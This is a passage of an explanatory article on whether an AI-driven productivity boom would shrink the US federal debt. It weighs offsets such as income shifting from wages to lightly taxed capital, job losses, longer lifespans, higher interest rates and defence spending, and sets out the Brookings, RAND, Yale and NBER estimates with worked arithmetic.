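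Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. A June study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which Pringle cites, is far more optimistic. It estimates from companies' revenues and employment that AI alone raises labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2026, and by more than 2 percent in finance and high-skill services.

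Both are unlikely to be right about the economy as a whole, and the Fed economists' view fits the San Francisco figures better. But they finished most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues also note that AI appears to have the features of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. Such technologies can raise productivity growth for many years, so a small effect by mid-2026 is weak evidence about the decade that Harris and colleagues model.

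## Lost revenue when AI replaces workers and income moves to capital

In the favourable Brookings case, revenue grows in step with GDP, so at today's tax take the government collects about 17.5 cents of every extra dollar of output. That is reasonable if wages and profits rise together. But AI could send most of the new income to the owners of companies, software and machines, who generally pay less tax on their gains than workers pay on wages. It could also put people out of work, so that they pay less tax and draw more benefits. Harris and colleagues count both effects among their five offsets.

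### Why capital income yields less tax

For top earners, the official tax rates on wages and profits are close once all the taxes are combined. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists a top income tax rate of 37 percent on wages, a corporate rate of 21 percent and a top rate of 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Wages are also subject to payroll tax, which funds Social Security and part of Medicare. This tax is roughly 15 percent of pay, split evenly between worker and employer, but only the Medicare part applies above an annual earnings cap. A very well-paid lawyer and her firm therefore together owe about 41 cents on an extra dollar of salary. If a company earns the extra dollar as profit, it owes 21 cents. A rich shareholder who takes the other 79 cents as a long-term capital gain owes about 19 cents more, for a total of about 40 cents.

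Many shareholders pay far less than those 19 cents. The government collects capital gains tax only when an owner sells, so someone whose shares rise by $1 million owes nothing on the gain that year and can postpone the tax for decades. If she dies still holding the shares, a rule called stepped-up basis lets her heirs treat their value on the day of her death as the purchase price, so nobody ever pays income tax on the $1 million. Axios adds that much of the country's capital sits in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which have their own tax protections.

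Companies can also avoid much of the 21 percent corporate tax. A profitable firm that buys $1 million of servers can deduct the full cost that year, which saves it $210,000 in tax. It later pays 21 percent on what the servers earn. If they earn just enough to justify the purchase, the early saving is worth about as much as the later tax. Data centres contain a lot of equipment. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO puts the total tax on this kind of break-even investment at about 6 percent for equipment and, after the next few years, about 21 percent for buildings.

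A framework for future tax policy from Brookings describes an extreme case, in which AI systems might one day run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centres and power plants. Such companies would pay few wages and report little taxable profit, so the economy could grow quickly while the Treasury collected almost nothing from the growth. The scenario is hypothetical, but rapid deductions for new equipment already reduce the taxable profit of companies that reinvest.

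### From 25.9 percent to 15 percent

Dynan and colleagues turned these rules into a single tax rate. They imagined an AI boom in which all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. CBO estimates that the richest fifth paid an average of 25.9 percent of its income in federal income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The economists then calculated how much less the richest fifth would pay if its new income came only from capital.

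The Brookings paper first estimates the tax rate on new investments that earn just enough to be worth making. It averages CBO's tax rates for equipment and buildings, which gives about 10 percent.

Existing assets and excess profits (profits above what an investor needs to justify the investment) face a higher rate. Here the economists combined the 21 percent corporate rate with a capital gains rate of 9 percent. They got the 9 percent by taking a third of 25.9 percent, as a rough allowance for postponed sales and stepped-up basis. The owner keeps 79 percent of the profit after corporate tax and 91 percent of that after capital gains tax:

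1 − (0.79 × 0.91) ≈ 28 percent.

They assumed that half of AI's capital income would be of each kind, which gave 19 percent. They then lowered this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion.

| Type of income | Tax rate | Tax on $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of the top fifth | 25.9% | $259 billion |
| Break-even new investment | 10% | $100 billion |
| Existing assets and excess profits | 28% | $280 billion |
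| Half of each | 19% | $190 billion |
| Half of each, after evasion | 15% | $150 billion |

The Treasury would therefore collect $150 billion on $1 trillion of new income instead of $259 billion. The budget would still improve, but by $109 billion a year less. In the economists' 30-year projections, that difference is large enough that a boom twice as fast lowers the debt ratio no more than the slower one does.

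The allowance for tax evasion is the weakest step in the calculation. Dynan and colleagues give no source for it, and without it the shortfall would be $69 billion instead of $109 billion. The capital gains rate matters less. Bove cites an IRS study that puts the effective rate nearer 5 percent, but using that rate would lower the final figure only from 15 percent to about 14 percent.

The tax rate on AI's capital income depends heavily on how much of that income is excess profit, which is assumed to be half. If all of it were excess profit, the rate would be 28 percent before evasion, slightly above the 25.9 percent average. If competition eliminated the excess profit, the rate would be 10 percent. A few AI companies with the power to overcharge would therefore bring in more tax revenue than competitive ones, though customers would be worse off.

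These figures are for new income. The Treasury loses money outright only when existing wages turn into profits, and at the same rates it loses about 11 cents per dollar converted. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion to national income and also turns some existing wages into profits. Total revenue would fall only if the converted wages exceeded about $1.4 trillion.

The lost revenue also depends on whose wages disappear. Dynan and colleagues note that low-paid workers may owe income tax at a rate close to or below the rate on capital. They still pay payroll tax, but the Treasury loses much less per dollar of pay when software replaces a call-centre worker than when it replaces a lawyer.

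### When AI is cheap and new jobs don't appear

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, compares four scenarios. They differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or roughly what their systems cost to run. Price and Suresh apply the scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI does all the work and to a transition in which AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

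If companies charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double for those profits to raise as much tax as the wages did. Doubling the 21 percent corporate rate gives 42 percent, close to the top rate on salaries, so they seem to compare corporate tax alone with tax on high pay. Dynan and colleagues' 28 percent rate also includes the tax shareholders pay, so their gap between taxes on wages and profits is smaller.

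If AI companies charge only what their systems cost to run, the replaced workers' wages don't become profits. Businesses that use human workers lose customers to very cheap AI services, prices fall, and the AI companies earn little. Tax revenue could then drop even if the economy produces as much as before, because the government taxes dollar amounts rather than the quantity produced. This resembles the deflation Musk described to Kamath. The Treasury would have less revenue to pay a debt fixed in dollars, and its position would be worse if the displaced workers found no new jobs.

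Price and Suresh find that even in the mildest outcome, where displaced workers look for new jobs and find ones with similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession.

Taxes on labour bring in about two thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a later RAND brief. (Price and Suresh's figure of 84 percent is higher because it covers all individual income and payroll taxes, including the income tax individuals pay on dividends, capital gains and business profits.) With federal revenue at 17.5 percent of GDP, labour taxes come to about 11.7 percent of GDP. If a tenth of this labour tax revenue disappeared and nothing replaced it, the government would lose roughly 1.2 percent of GDP, or $370 billion a year in today's economy. That is about half the $707 billion a year that would close Auerbach and Gale's fiscal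 gap.

The true loss could be larger or smaller. Wenger expects AI to hit highly paid workers hardest, including lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals, and they pay a disproportionate share of income tax. But any profits that replaced their wages would yield some tax. The brief also spreads the displacement, 10 to 15 percent of all hours worked, over 15 years. At that pace, some affected workers would retire and younger people would train for something else.

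### Half the revenue from the same growth

In July 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale estimated how a shift of income to capital would change the revenue from an AI boom. In its rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year while the labour share falls. Axios reports that revenue in 2030 is then $216 billion higher than it would otherwise be. By comparison, CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year. With slow AI growth, revenue hardly changes.

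The researchers estimate that the shift to capital roughly halves the gain, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*, which summarises a New York Times article. CBO's figures imply a similar reduction. If the economy grew by 3.3 percent a year instead of about 1.8 percent for four years, it would be about 6 percent larger in 2030. At 17.5 cents of revenue per dollar, the extra output would bring in about $400 billion, nearly twice the Yale figure.

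Yale's $216 billion is less than 10 cents per extra dollar of GDP, below Dynan and colleagues' 15 cents. This is probably because a falling labour share moves some existing income from wages to profits, and the revenue the government loses on that income offsets part of what it gains from growth.

A shift this large would cut the saving in the favourable Brookings case from $2.2 trillion to about $1.1 trillion, because in the simple method used earlier, halving the extra revenue each year also halves the interest saved. The change in the tax base could account for most of the loss that Harris and colleagues attribute to all five offsets combined. They may well assume a milder shift, since their total also includes the other four offsets.

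John Iselin, one of the Yale researchers, told Axios that without substantial changes to capital taxes the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". He and his colleague Ryan Nunn still project that AI growth would raise revenue.

### How many people would leave work

In the Brookings labour-market scenario, AI also shrinks the workforce. Bove reports "a 3% drop in the labor force participation rate", equivalent to about 6 million fewer people working by 2036. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, now roughly 62 percent. A 3 percent drop would take it to about 60 percent, or to about 59 if the figure means percentage points.

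The figure of 6 million workers suggests that Bove means a 3 percent fall in the labour force, rather than a fall of 3 percentage points in the participation rate. The labour force is about 170 million people, so 3 percent of it is about 5 million. Three percentage points would be 3 percent of everyone aged 16 and over, or more than 8 million people. Six million is closer to the first number. Bove's comparison with the pandemic supports the larger reading, because participation fell by about 3 percentage points in the spring of 2020, though about half of that loss reversed within months. The smaller reading is more likely, and it would still be a severe shock. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to research that Dynan and colleagues cite.

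In the Brookings scenario, 6 million people leave the work force in ten years, which is also a faster pace than economists expect even if AI advances rapidly. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* describes a survey in which economists considered a world where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast was that the participation rate would fall to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

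If those 6 million people earned average wages and the government collected no other tax to replace what they paid, it would lose about 0.4 percent of GDP, or $190 billion in 2036. That is less than a tenth of the $2.2 trillion saving. But much of their pay might become profit for their former employers, and the government collects some tax on profits. Adding the full $190 billion to the loss from the shift to capital would therefore count some of the lost revenue twice.

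The government would also spend more on benefits. Unemployment insurance generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, so it would do little for people who never return to work. Bove reports that in the scenario, millions more people enter programmes such as disability insurance and SNAP, which helps low-income households buy food. Many displaced workers would lose their employer health insurance, and Dynan and colleagues expect this to put pressure on Congress to expand public coverage.

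### Will displaced workers find new jobs?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the opposing view in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It argues that most workers who lose jobs to AI will move to other occupations, as workers did after industrial machinery, computers and the internet arrived. It points out that the labour share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

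ITIF also calculated how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue shrank. It started with a labour share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which ordinary GDP growth would raise to $4.9 trillion the next year. The labour share would have to drop to about 52 percent that year to cancel the increase, and to about 21 percent after ten years to hold revenue below its starting level. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it subtracts the lost tax on wages without adding any tax on the profits that replace them.

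However, revenue relative to GDP matters far more for the debt than whether revenue falls in dollars. Revenue normally grows every year, through inflation if nothing else, and so does spending, so a government whose revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for a decade would be in deep trouble. Even a one-off fall in the labour share would reduce revenue relative to GDP. At Dynan and colleagues' rates, moving 5 percent of GDP from the wages of well-paid workers to capital would cost about 0.55 percent of GDP a year, or $175 billion in today's economy. That is a quarter of the amount needed to close Auerbach and Gale's fiscal gap.

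The historical evidence for re-employment is mixed. Dynan and colleagues cite a study of American telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches. Ten years later, they tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest, employment generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people took the new jobs. The evidence therefore supports ITIF more on total employment than on what happens to displaced workers. The Treasury benefits when total employment recovers, whoever fills the jobs, but it may also have to support the displaced workers who never found another job.

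Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. Labour's share of nonfarm output fell to 54.1 percent in the first quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to a summary on Altiorem, an online library of finance research. ITIF uses a different measure, so its own series hasn't necessarily dropped below 57 percent, but a record low is still hard to reconcile with its description of a stable share. The low is also only weak evidence that AI is reducing labour's share, because the share had been declining since around 2000 and most firms were still using AI lightly in mid-2026. That light use also means that healthy job numbers this year would be a poor guide to 2036.

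Forecasts of the labour share vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, presents three scenarios through 2030. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, which would not surprise ITIF. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly 20 percent of cognitive workers have no job, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

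GDP also grows by 15 percent a year by the end of the extreme scenario, which is the kind of growth Musk predicts. At that speed, the tax treatment of capital matters much less. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, total wages stay the same as long as GDP grows by a third, which takes about two years at 15 percent. Even if all the extra output from one year of such growth went to capital, taxing it at 15 percent would raise about $700 billion, nearly as much as the primary deficit. The shift to capital hurts the budget most when AI replaces many workers without making the economy grow much faster.

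### Congress could change the rates

The loss of revenue depends on tax law, which Congress can change. Sarin and Clausing propose reforms that would narrow the gap directly, such as higher capital gains rates and an end to stepped-up basis. Price and Suresh would rely more on corporate and excise taxes and stop companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Vinod Khosla, who co-founded the technology company Sun Microsystems, has asked whether the government should tax capital gains like ordinary income, Dynan and colleagues report.

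ITIF warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research, slowing the growth that is supposed to help the budget. That is a real risk with some taxes, but a higher corporate tax rate does less to discourage buying equipment. When the rate rises, a firm that deducts the full cost of its servers saves more tax from the deduction, which roughly cancels the higher tax on a break-even purchase. Most of the increase therefore falls on excess profits. A higher rate could still lead companies to move profits abroad or build fewer data centres in the US.

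Congress may not raise taxes on capital to make up for the lost revenue. Its large tax laws of 2017 and 2025 both cut taxes. Douglas Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015 and wrote the July paper with Dynan and Sheiner, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. This is a problem for Musk's argument that AI is necessary because politicians won't make hard fiscal choices. If he is right about the politicians, they are also unlikely to raise taxes on capital, and each dollar of growth from AI will reduce the debt by less.

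## Added spending from longer lives, interest and defence

The other three offsets in the Brookings paper raise spending. AI could help people live longer and collect benefits for more years, push up the interest rate on the debt, and draw the US into an arms race. The interest and defence costs look small next to the $2.2 trillion saving in the favourable case. Longer lives cost more, but the savings could cover that cost if AI also made medical care much cheaper.

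### Longer lives

If AI helps doctors catch diseases earlier and choose better treatments, more people will reach 65, and those already past it will live longer. Almost all of them draw Social Security and Medicare. Spending on both programs would rise without a new vote in Congress, because the law promises these benefits to everyone who qualifies. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, estimates that the US spends at least six times, and perhaps ten times, as much on older people as on young ones (Lichtenberg, *The national debt's 20-year deadline and baby boomers' spending problem*, 2026).

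According to Bove, there would be 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 in a highly disruptive scenario. The Social Security trustees assume that death rates fall by 0.74 percent a year, which gives 71.2 million people aged 65 or over in 2034. In *The Fiscal Frontier*, the earlier Brookings paper on old-age programmes, Harris and colleagues calculated that there would be 73.8 million if death rates fell by 3 percent a year from 2023. On that path, the number of extra people passes 3 million in about 2035 and reaches 9.2 million in 2044. An AI boom that starts in 2026 would have three fewer years to lower death rates, so they would have to fall by nearly 4 percent a year to add 3 million people by 2036.

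That would be very fast, since even the trustees' alternative projection has death rates falling by only 1.24 percent a year. Harris and colleagues point to Japan, where death rates fell by about 6 percent a year from 1948 to 1958. But Japan was recovering from a war, and researchers attribute the improvement to changes such as more protein in the diet, regular school check-ups and farm reform. The US has fewer gains of that kind left to make.

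Bove cites an AI system that identifies patients at risk of sepsis. Researchers have linked the system to a 17 percent relative fall in deaths. That is a large effect, but it is a one-time drop in one group of patients. Adding 3 million people would require death rates at every age to fall by about a third in ten years.

### When better medicine saves money

The same advances that keep people alive could also make each patient cheaper to treat. *The Fiscal Frontier* is mostly about whether those savings would outweigh the added spending from longer lives. The first version, from October 2024, included AI's effect on productivity across the economy, and Harris and colleagues projected that AI could raise the 2044 deficit by as much as 1 percent of GDP or lower it by as much as 1.5 percent. In the February 2025 revision, they left out productivity and tax revenue to concentrate on Social Security,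 Medicare and the interest on any change in borrowing. The range became less favourable, from an increase of 1.6 percent of GDP to a decrease of 0.8 percent.

The revised paper has four scenarios, which differ in how fast death rates fall, how much care Medicare patients use and how fast the price of that care rises. The changes in use and price below are in percentage points of annual growth, compared with the trustees' projections.

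| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates | Use of care | Price of care | Change in 2036 deficit | Change in 2044 deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 2% | none | none | +$155 billion | +$561 billion |
| Modest efficiency gains | 2% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −$114 billion | −$204 billion |
| Major advance, patients need less care | 3% | −1 | −1 | −$251 billion | −$490 billion |
| Major advance, patients seek more care | 3% | +1 | −1 | +$269 billion | +$975 billion |

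The two scenarios with a major advance assume the same fall in death rates and the same slowdown in price growth. They differ only in whether patients use less care or more. This difference changes the 2036 deficit by $520 billion and the 2044 deficit by nearly $1.5 trillion.

There is evidence that AI could either lower or raise health spending. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which automated screening for diabetic eye disease cost 23 percent less than the usual method and worked just as well. About a quarter of US health spending goes on administration, much of which software could plausibly do. But a review of earlier research attributed an average of 35 percent of the growth in health spending to new technology. New technology often makes a single treatment cheaper, but it also lets doctors treat diseases they couldn't treat before and find more people to treat, some of whom don't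 need it. One study estimated that over 30 years, screening led doctors to diagnose 1.3 million American women with breast cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

Past experience therefore suggests that patients will probably seek more care. AI could be different because people can use it at home to check symptoms or manage a chronic illness, which would replace some doctor visits. Even then, Medicare would save money only if hospitals and drug companies passed on their lower costs, and Harris and colleagues think it is unclear how much of the savings they would pass on.

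Medicare also saves little if AI mainly improves other industries. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 percent to 2.7 percent, the deficit would still deepen under current policy, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. This is partly because higher incomes raise both demand and prices in an inefficient health sector. If software firms can pay much more, hospitals have to raise wages to keep their staff, even if they are no more productive than before. Harris and colleagues are more hopeful in the 2026 paper, suggesting that a productivity boom could reduce the inefficiency.

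Based on these scenarios, 3 million extra older people would add about $225 billion to the deficit in 2036, before any savings on care. In the scenario where patients seek more care, the slower growth in prices and the faster growth in use roughly cancel out, so nearly all of the $269 billion in 2036 is the cost of longer lives. There would be about 3.6 million extra older people by then, at about $75,000 each, including interest on what the government had already borrowed for them. The scenario with longer lives only gives a similar figure per person. The true cost may be higher, because *The Fiscal Frontier* leaves out Medicaid, which pays for much of the country's nursing-home care.

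### Would healthier people work longer?

People who stay healthy for longer might also retire later, and the tax on their wages would help pay for their benefits. *The Fiscal Frontier* doesn't count this revenue because it holds the tax base fixed. Harris and colleagues argue that the extra payroll tax would make only a modest difference, because Social Security pays larger benefits to people who have paid in more.

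That answer works for payroll tax but not for income tax, because paying income tax doesn't increase anyone's pension. Medicare would also save some money, because a large employer's health insurance pays before Medicare does for employees over 65.

But covering $225 billion would take about 7 million more older workers, based on the earlier estimate for displaced workers that 6 million people on average wages would pay about $190 billion in tax in 2036. Roughly one in five Americans over 65 has a job or is looking for one. At that rate, there would be about 14 million of them in 2036, and the number would have to rise by half in ten years. The share of over-65s in the labour force rose by about half between 2000 and 2019, from 13 percent to 20 percent, but that took nearly twice as long.

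Few of these workers would be people whose lives AI saves. Most deaths occur among the very old, so if death rates fall equally at every age, most of the people saved would be well past working age. The extra workers would have to come from the much larger group of people in their sixties and early seventies who would have lived anyway. Employers would also have to hire them, which is less likely if AI is putting 6 million people out of work at the same time.

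### Higher interest rates

AI companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres. When they borrow or sell shares, they compete with the Treasury for people's savings, and savers can demand a higher return. Harris and colleagues expect this to raise the neutral rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens. Treasury borrowing costs tend to follow that rate.

Auclert, Malmberg, Rognlie and Straub explain the mechanism more fully in a 2025 paper, which Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, applies to AI. They treat the interest rate as the price that balances the supply of assets, such as bonds, shares and equipment, with the wealth people want to hold. AI would increase the supply of assets by raising expected profits and requiring a lot of new equipment. It would also reduce demand for them, because faster growth makes young workers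 richer relative to retirees, and the young save less. The economists estimate that the productivity slowdown since the 1950s lowered interest rates by 1.18 percentage points. If AI reversed the whole slowdown, rates would rise by the same amount.

Bove reports that in the Brookings paper, AI adds around $60 billion to debt service costs "by 2036". That probably means the cost in 2036 alone. If it is a total for the decade, the yearly cost is smaller. According to Fortune, the government was already spending $88 billion a month on interest in the spring of 2026, so $60 billion is about three weeks of interest at that rate.

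The $60 billion figure looks low for such a large boom. It is roughly what the Treasury would pay if the average interest rate rose by 0.1 percentage points on the $56 trillion of debt that CBO projects for 2036. A rise of 1.18 points across the whole debt would cost about $660 billion a year. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the Treasury pays a new rate only when it sells new bonds. Harris and colleagues also count higher interest rates among the effects of any productivity boom, so the $2.2 trillion saving may already account for some of the cost.

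Higher interest costs always increase the deficit, but not always the debt ratio. With debt at 118 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 4.0 percent and growth of 3.8 percent, the ratio rises by about 0.2 points a year before counting the primary deficit. If interest and growth both rise by a point, to 5.0 and 4.8 percent, the ratio still rises by about 0.2 points a year. If only the interest rate rises by a point, the ratio rises by nearly 1.4 points a year.

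Faster growth helps the government at first because it immediately makes the whole debt smaller relative to GDP, while higher interest rates apply only to new borrowing. Silicon Continent notes that Auclert and colleagues expect a US productivity boom to raise growth by more than interest rates, which would make the debt easier to carry.

Higher interest rates do harm when growth doesn't rise with them. Silicon Continent warns that this could happen in Europe, which could be slow to adopt AI but would still have to pay the higher rates that an American boom creates in world markets. France has debt of 113 percent of GDP, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would require permanent tax rises or spending cuts of about 1 percent of GDP.

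The US could face a similar problem if AI investment pushes up interest rates before it raises productivity. Companies are raising money for data centres now, but the productivity gains may come years later or be smaller than expected. In the meantime, the Treasury would pay higher rates without the extra revenue. One extra percentage point of interest on today's $32 trillion of debt held by the public would cost $320 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP.

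### An arms race

If other countries increase military spending to keep up with what American AI companies can do, the US may feel it has to respond. Bove reports that this could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the next decade, an average of more than $35 billion a year. If the spending built up steadily from nothing, it would reach about $65 billion in 2036.

It is hard to judge how much of this spending AI would cause. The US was competing with China over ships and missiles long before the current AI boom, and the Pentagon would have bought some new weapons anyway. The calculation should include only spending that would not have happened without AI. AI could also save money, for instance if cheap drones replaced crewed aircraft. Unlike Social Security payments, defence spending is also a political choice that Congress makes each year.

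Political decisions can also greatly affect defence spending. Fortune (2026) reported President Trump's plan to raise it to $1.5 trillion a year, and did not attribute the plan to AI. The military budget is currently below the roughly $1 trillion annual interest bill, so the plan would add at least $450 billion a year. One year of that increase would be more than the AI arms race adds over ten years.

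In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races already under way, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement. That makes extra military spending more likely, but doesn't show how much the Treasury would pay. Private investors fund much of the race between companies, and the military can buy the results without having paid for all of the research.

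The $350 billion is only about 0.1 percent of GDP over the decade, and it would be far too low if the rivalry became as intense as the Cold War. Defence spending fell by 1.4 percent of GDP between 1993 and 2000, and reversing that fall would cost about $650 billion in 2036 alone.

### Which offsets do most of the work

The composite scenario combines the broad productivity boom with the labour-market and health shocks, so all five offsets can operate together. According to Pringle, they cancel between half and two thirds of the improvement. That is $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of the $2.2 trillion improvement in 2036.

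Interest and defence together cost far less, about $100 billion to $125 billion in 2036, or roughly 5 percent of the saving. The $350 billion defence figure is easy to misread because it covers ten years, while the $2.2 trillion covers only one.

Longer lives add about $225 billion to spending. The loss of 6 million workers reduces tax revenue by about $190 billion, and if half of them drew $25,000 a year in government benefits, that would add $75 billion. The four offsets together come to about $500 billion to $600 billion.

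Neither Bove nor Pringle gives a dollar figure for the shift of income from wages to capital. But if the total is right and the estimates for the other offsets are roughly right, this shift must account for most of the remaining amount, about $500 billion to $1 trillion.

| Offset | Approximate cost in 2036 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Income moves to capital | $500 billion to $1 trillion | Total minus the other four |
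| Longer lives | $225 billion | 3 million people at $75,000 each |
| Fewer workers | $190 billion to $265 billion | Lost tax on 6 million average wages, with or without benefits |
| Higher interest rates | $60 billion | Bove's figure, read as a yearly cost |
| Arms race | $35 billion to $65 billion | $350 billion spread over ten years |

The estimate for the shift to capital is plausible. The Yale researchers found that such a shift roughly halves the revenue gained from rapid AI growth, which here would mean a loss of about $1.1 trillion. Dynan and colleagues' lower tax rate on AI's capital income implies a loss of about 40 percent, or $0.9 trillion. A somewhat milder shift would be enough to account for the gap. Slower growth could also explain some of it, since an economy with 6 million fewer workers may produce less.

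The costs can't simply be added together, because the offsets affect one another. Some of the lost tax on wages falls under both the shift to capital and the loss of workers. Silicon Continent also points out that greater inequality would increase saving and so hold interest rates down, though it expects this effect to be small. The shift to capital, which costs the Treasury the most, could therefore slightly reduce its interest payments.

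Harris and colleagues' "more than half" fits Pringle's range of half to two thirds. If the offsets cancelled 55 percent of the saving, for example, a journalist could reasonably round that to half, and about $1 trillion would be left. If they cancelled two thirds, the remainder would be about $730 billion. Both amounts are consistent with Bove's "$1 trillion or less". The larger offsets presumably come from the composite scenario, where the government has to support displaced workers and a larger retired population at once.

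The remaining saving of $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion would reduce the 2036 deficit from $3.1 trillion to between $2.0 trillion and $2.4 trillion. That is 4.3 to 5.1 percent of the GDP that CBO projects, and a deficit of about 4.3 percent would keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady. But the boom would also make GDP larger, so the same deficit would be a smaller share of it, and the debt ratio could still fall for as long as the fast growth continued.

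Spending from longer lives would probably become a much larger part of the total after 2036. In the *Fiscal Frontier* scenario where patients seek more care, the yearly cost rises from $269 billion in 2036 to $975 billion in 2044, because each year's survivors join those of earlier years. By then it could be about as large as the loss from the shift to capital, unless AI has also reduced how much care older people need.

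## Why growth helps only if spending lags behind it

The Brookings model stops in 2036, before most of the projected rise in the debt. In a July 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner look thirty years ahead and find that faster growth could lower the debt ratio a great deal by 2056. Most of that improvement comes from assuming that federal spending would grow more slowly than the economy.

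### Four scenarios for 2056

CBO projects debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056. Its forecast already includes 0.1 percentage point a year of growth from AI, and the economists add more. In their first three scenarios, total factor productivity (TFP) in nonfarm businesses grows by 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent, which makes the economy about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, and 16 percent larger after thirty. In the fourth, TFP grows by 2.1 percent a year and the economy ends up 35 percent larger. The last row shows a variant of the fourth scenario.

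| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP (39 points lower) |
| Higher inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 126% (49 lower) |
| Job losses, but new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | Richest fifth | 126% (49 lower) |
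| Permanent job losses | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% (49 lower) |
| Permanent job losses, labour shares the gains | 1 point | Same | Owners and workers in the richest fifth | 81% (94 lower) |

Greater inequality lowers the debt because the richest fifth of households pay a larger share of their income in federal taxes than the average household, so the Treasury collects about 5 cents more on each extra dollar that goes to them. The extra revenue outweighs the cost of covering people who stay poor enough for Medicaid.

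The job losses in the third scenario don't change the debt because Dynan and colleagues assume other people work longer hours or become more skilled, which keeps GDP the same. They also leave out the extra benefits that people without work would draw, so 49 points is probably too favourable. In the fourth scenario AI adds twice as much to TFP growth, but all the new income goes to capital, and the lower tax on capital income cancels the benefit of the extra growth.

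In the paper's most favourable variant for Musk's argument, well-paid workers share the gains and debt falls to 81 percent of GDP, below today's 101 percent. A large enough boom could therefore reduce the debt ratio, but it would have to add a full percentage point to TFP growth every year for thirty years, and Dynan and colleagues don't estimate how likely that is.

### Where the 39 points come from

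Dynan and colleagues break down the result for the first scenario, in which debt ends up 39 points below the baseline:

- 30 points come from non-interest spending, which is smaller relative to GDP than in the baseline.
- 7 points come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates.
- 2 points come from revenue, which is slightly larger relative to GDP.

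Higher revenue accounts for surprisingly little of the gain, given that a richer country pays much more tax. Suppose an economy produces $100, and the government collects $18 and spends $20. If output and revenue both grow by 10 percent, revenue rises to $19.80. If spending stays at $20, the deficit falls from $2 to $0.20. But if spending also grows by 10 percent, to $22, the deficit is $2.20, still 2 percent of GDP. The extra tax shrinks the deficit relative to GDP only if spending grows more slowly than the economy, which is why the economists attribute most of the gain to spending.

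Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. After thirty years, this raises annual revenue by only 0.14 percent of GDP, or about $45 billion in today's economy.

Interest rates affect the debt more than tax brackets do. CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as total factor productivity growth does. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in 2056 would be another 12 percentage points of GDP lower.

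### The rules that hold spending back

Some of the lag in spending comes from the law and some from the methods CBO uses to make projections.

| Type of spending | What happens when the economy grows faster |
|---|---|
| Social Security | Benefits for new retirees rise with wages, but benefits for existing retirees rise only with prices |
| Medicare | No change for ten years, then spending per person rises with GDP per person |
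| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Much like Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Other benefits, such as SNAP and veterans' benefits | No change |
| Discretionary spending | Rises with inflation for ten years, then moves over five years to growing with GDP |

The Social Security rule is set by law. Someone who retires at 67 and lives to 87 receives a pension that buys the same amount throughout. If real wages grow by 1.5 percent a year, workers earn 35 percent more at the end of those twenty years. At 2 percent a year, they earn 49 percent more, but the pension buys no more than it would at 1.5 percent.

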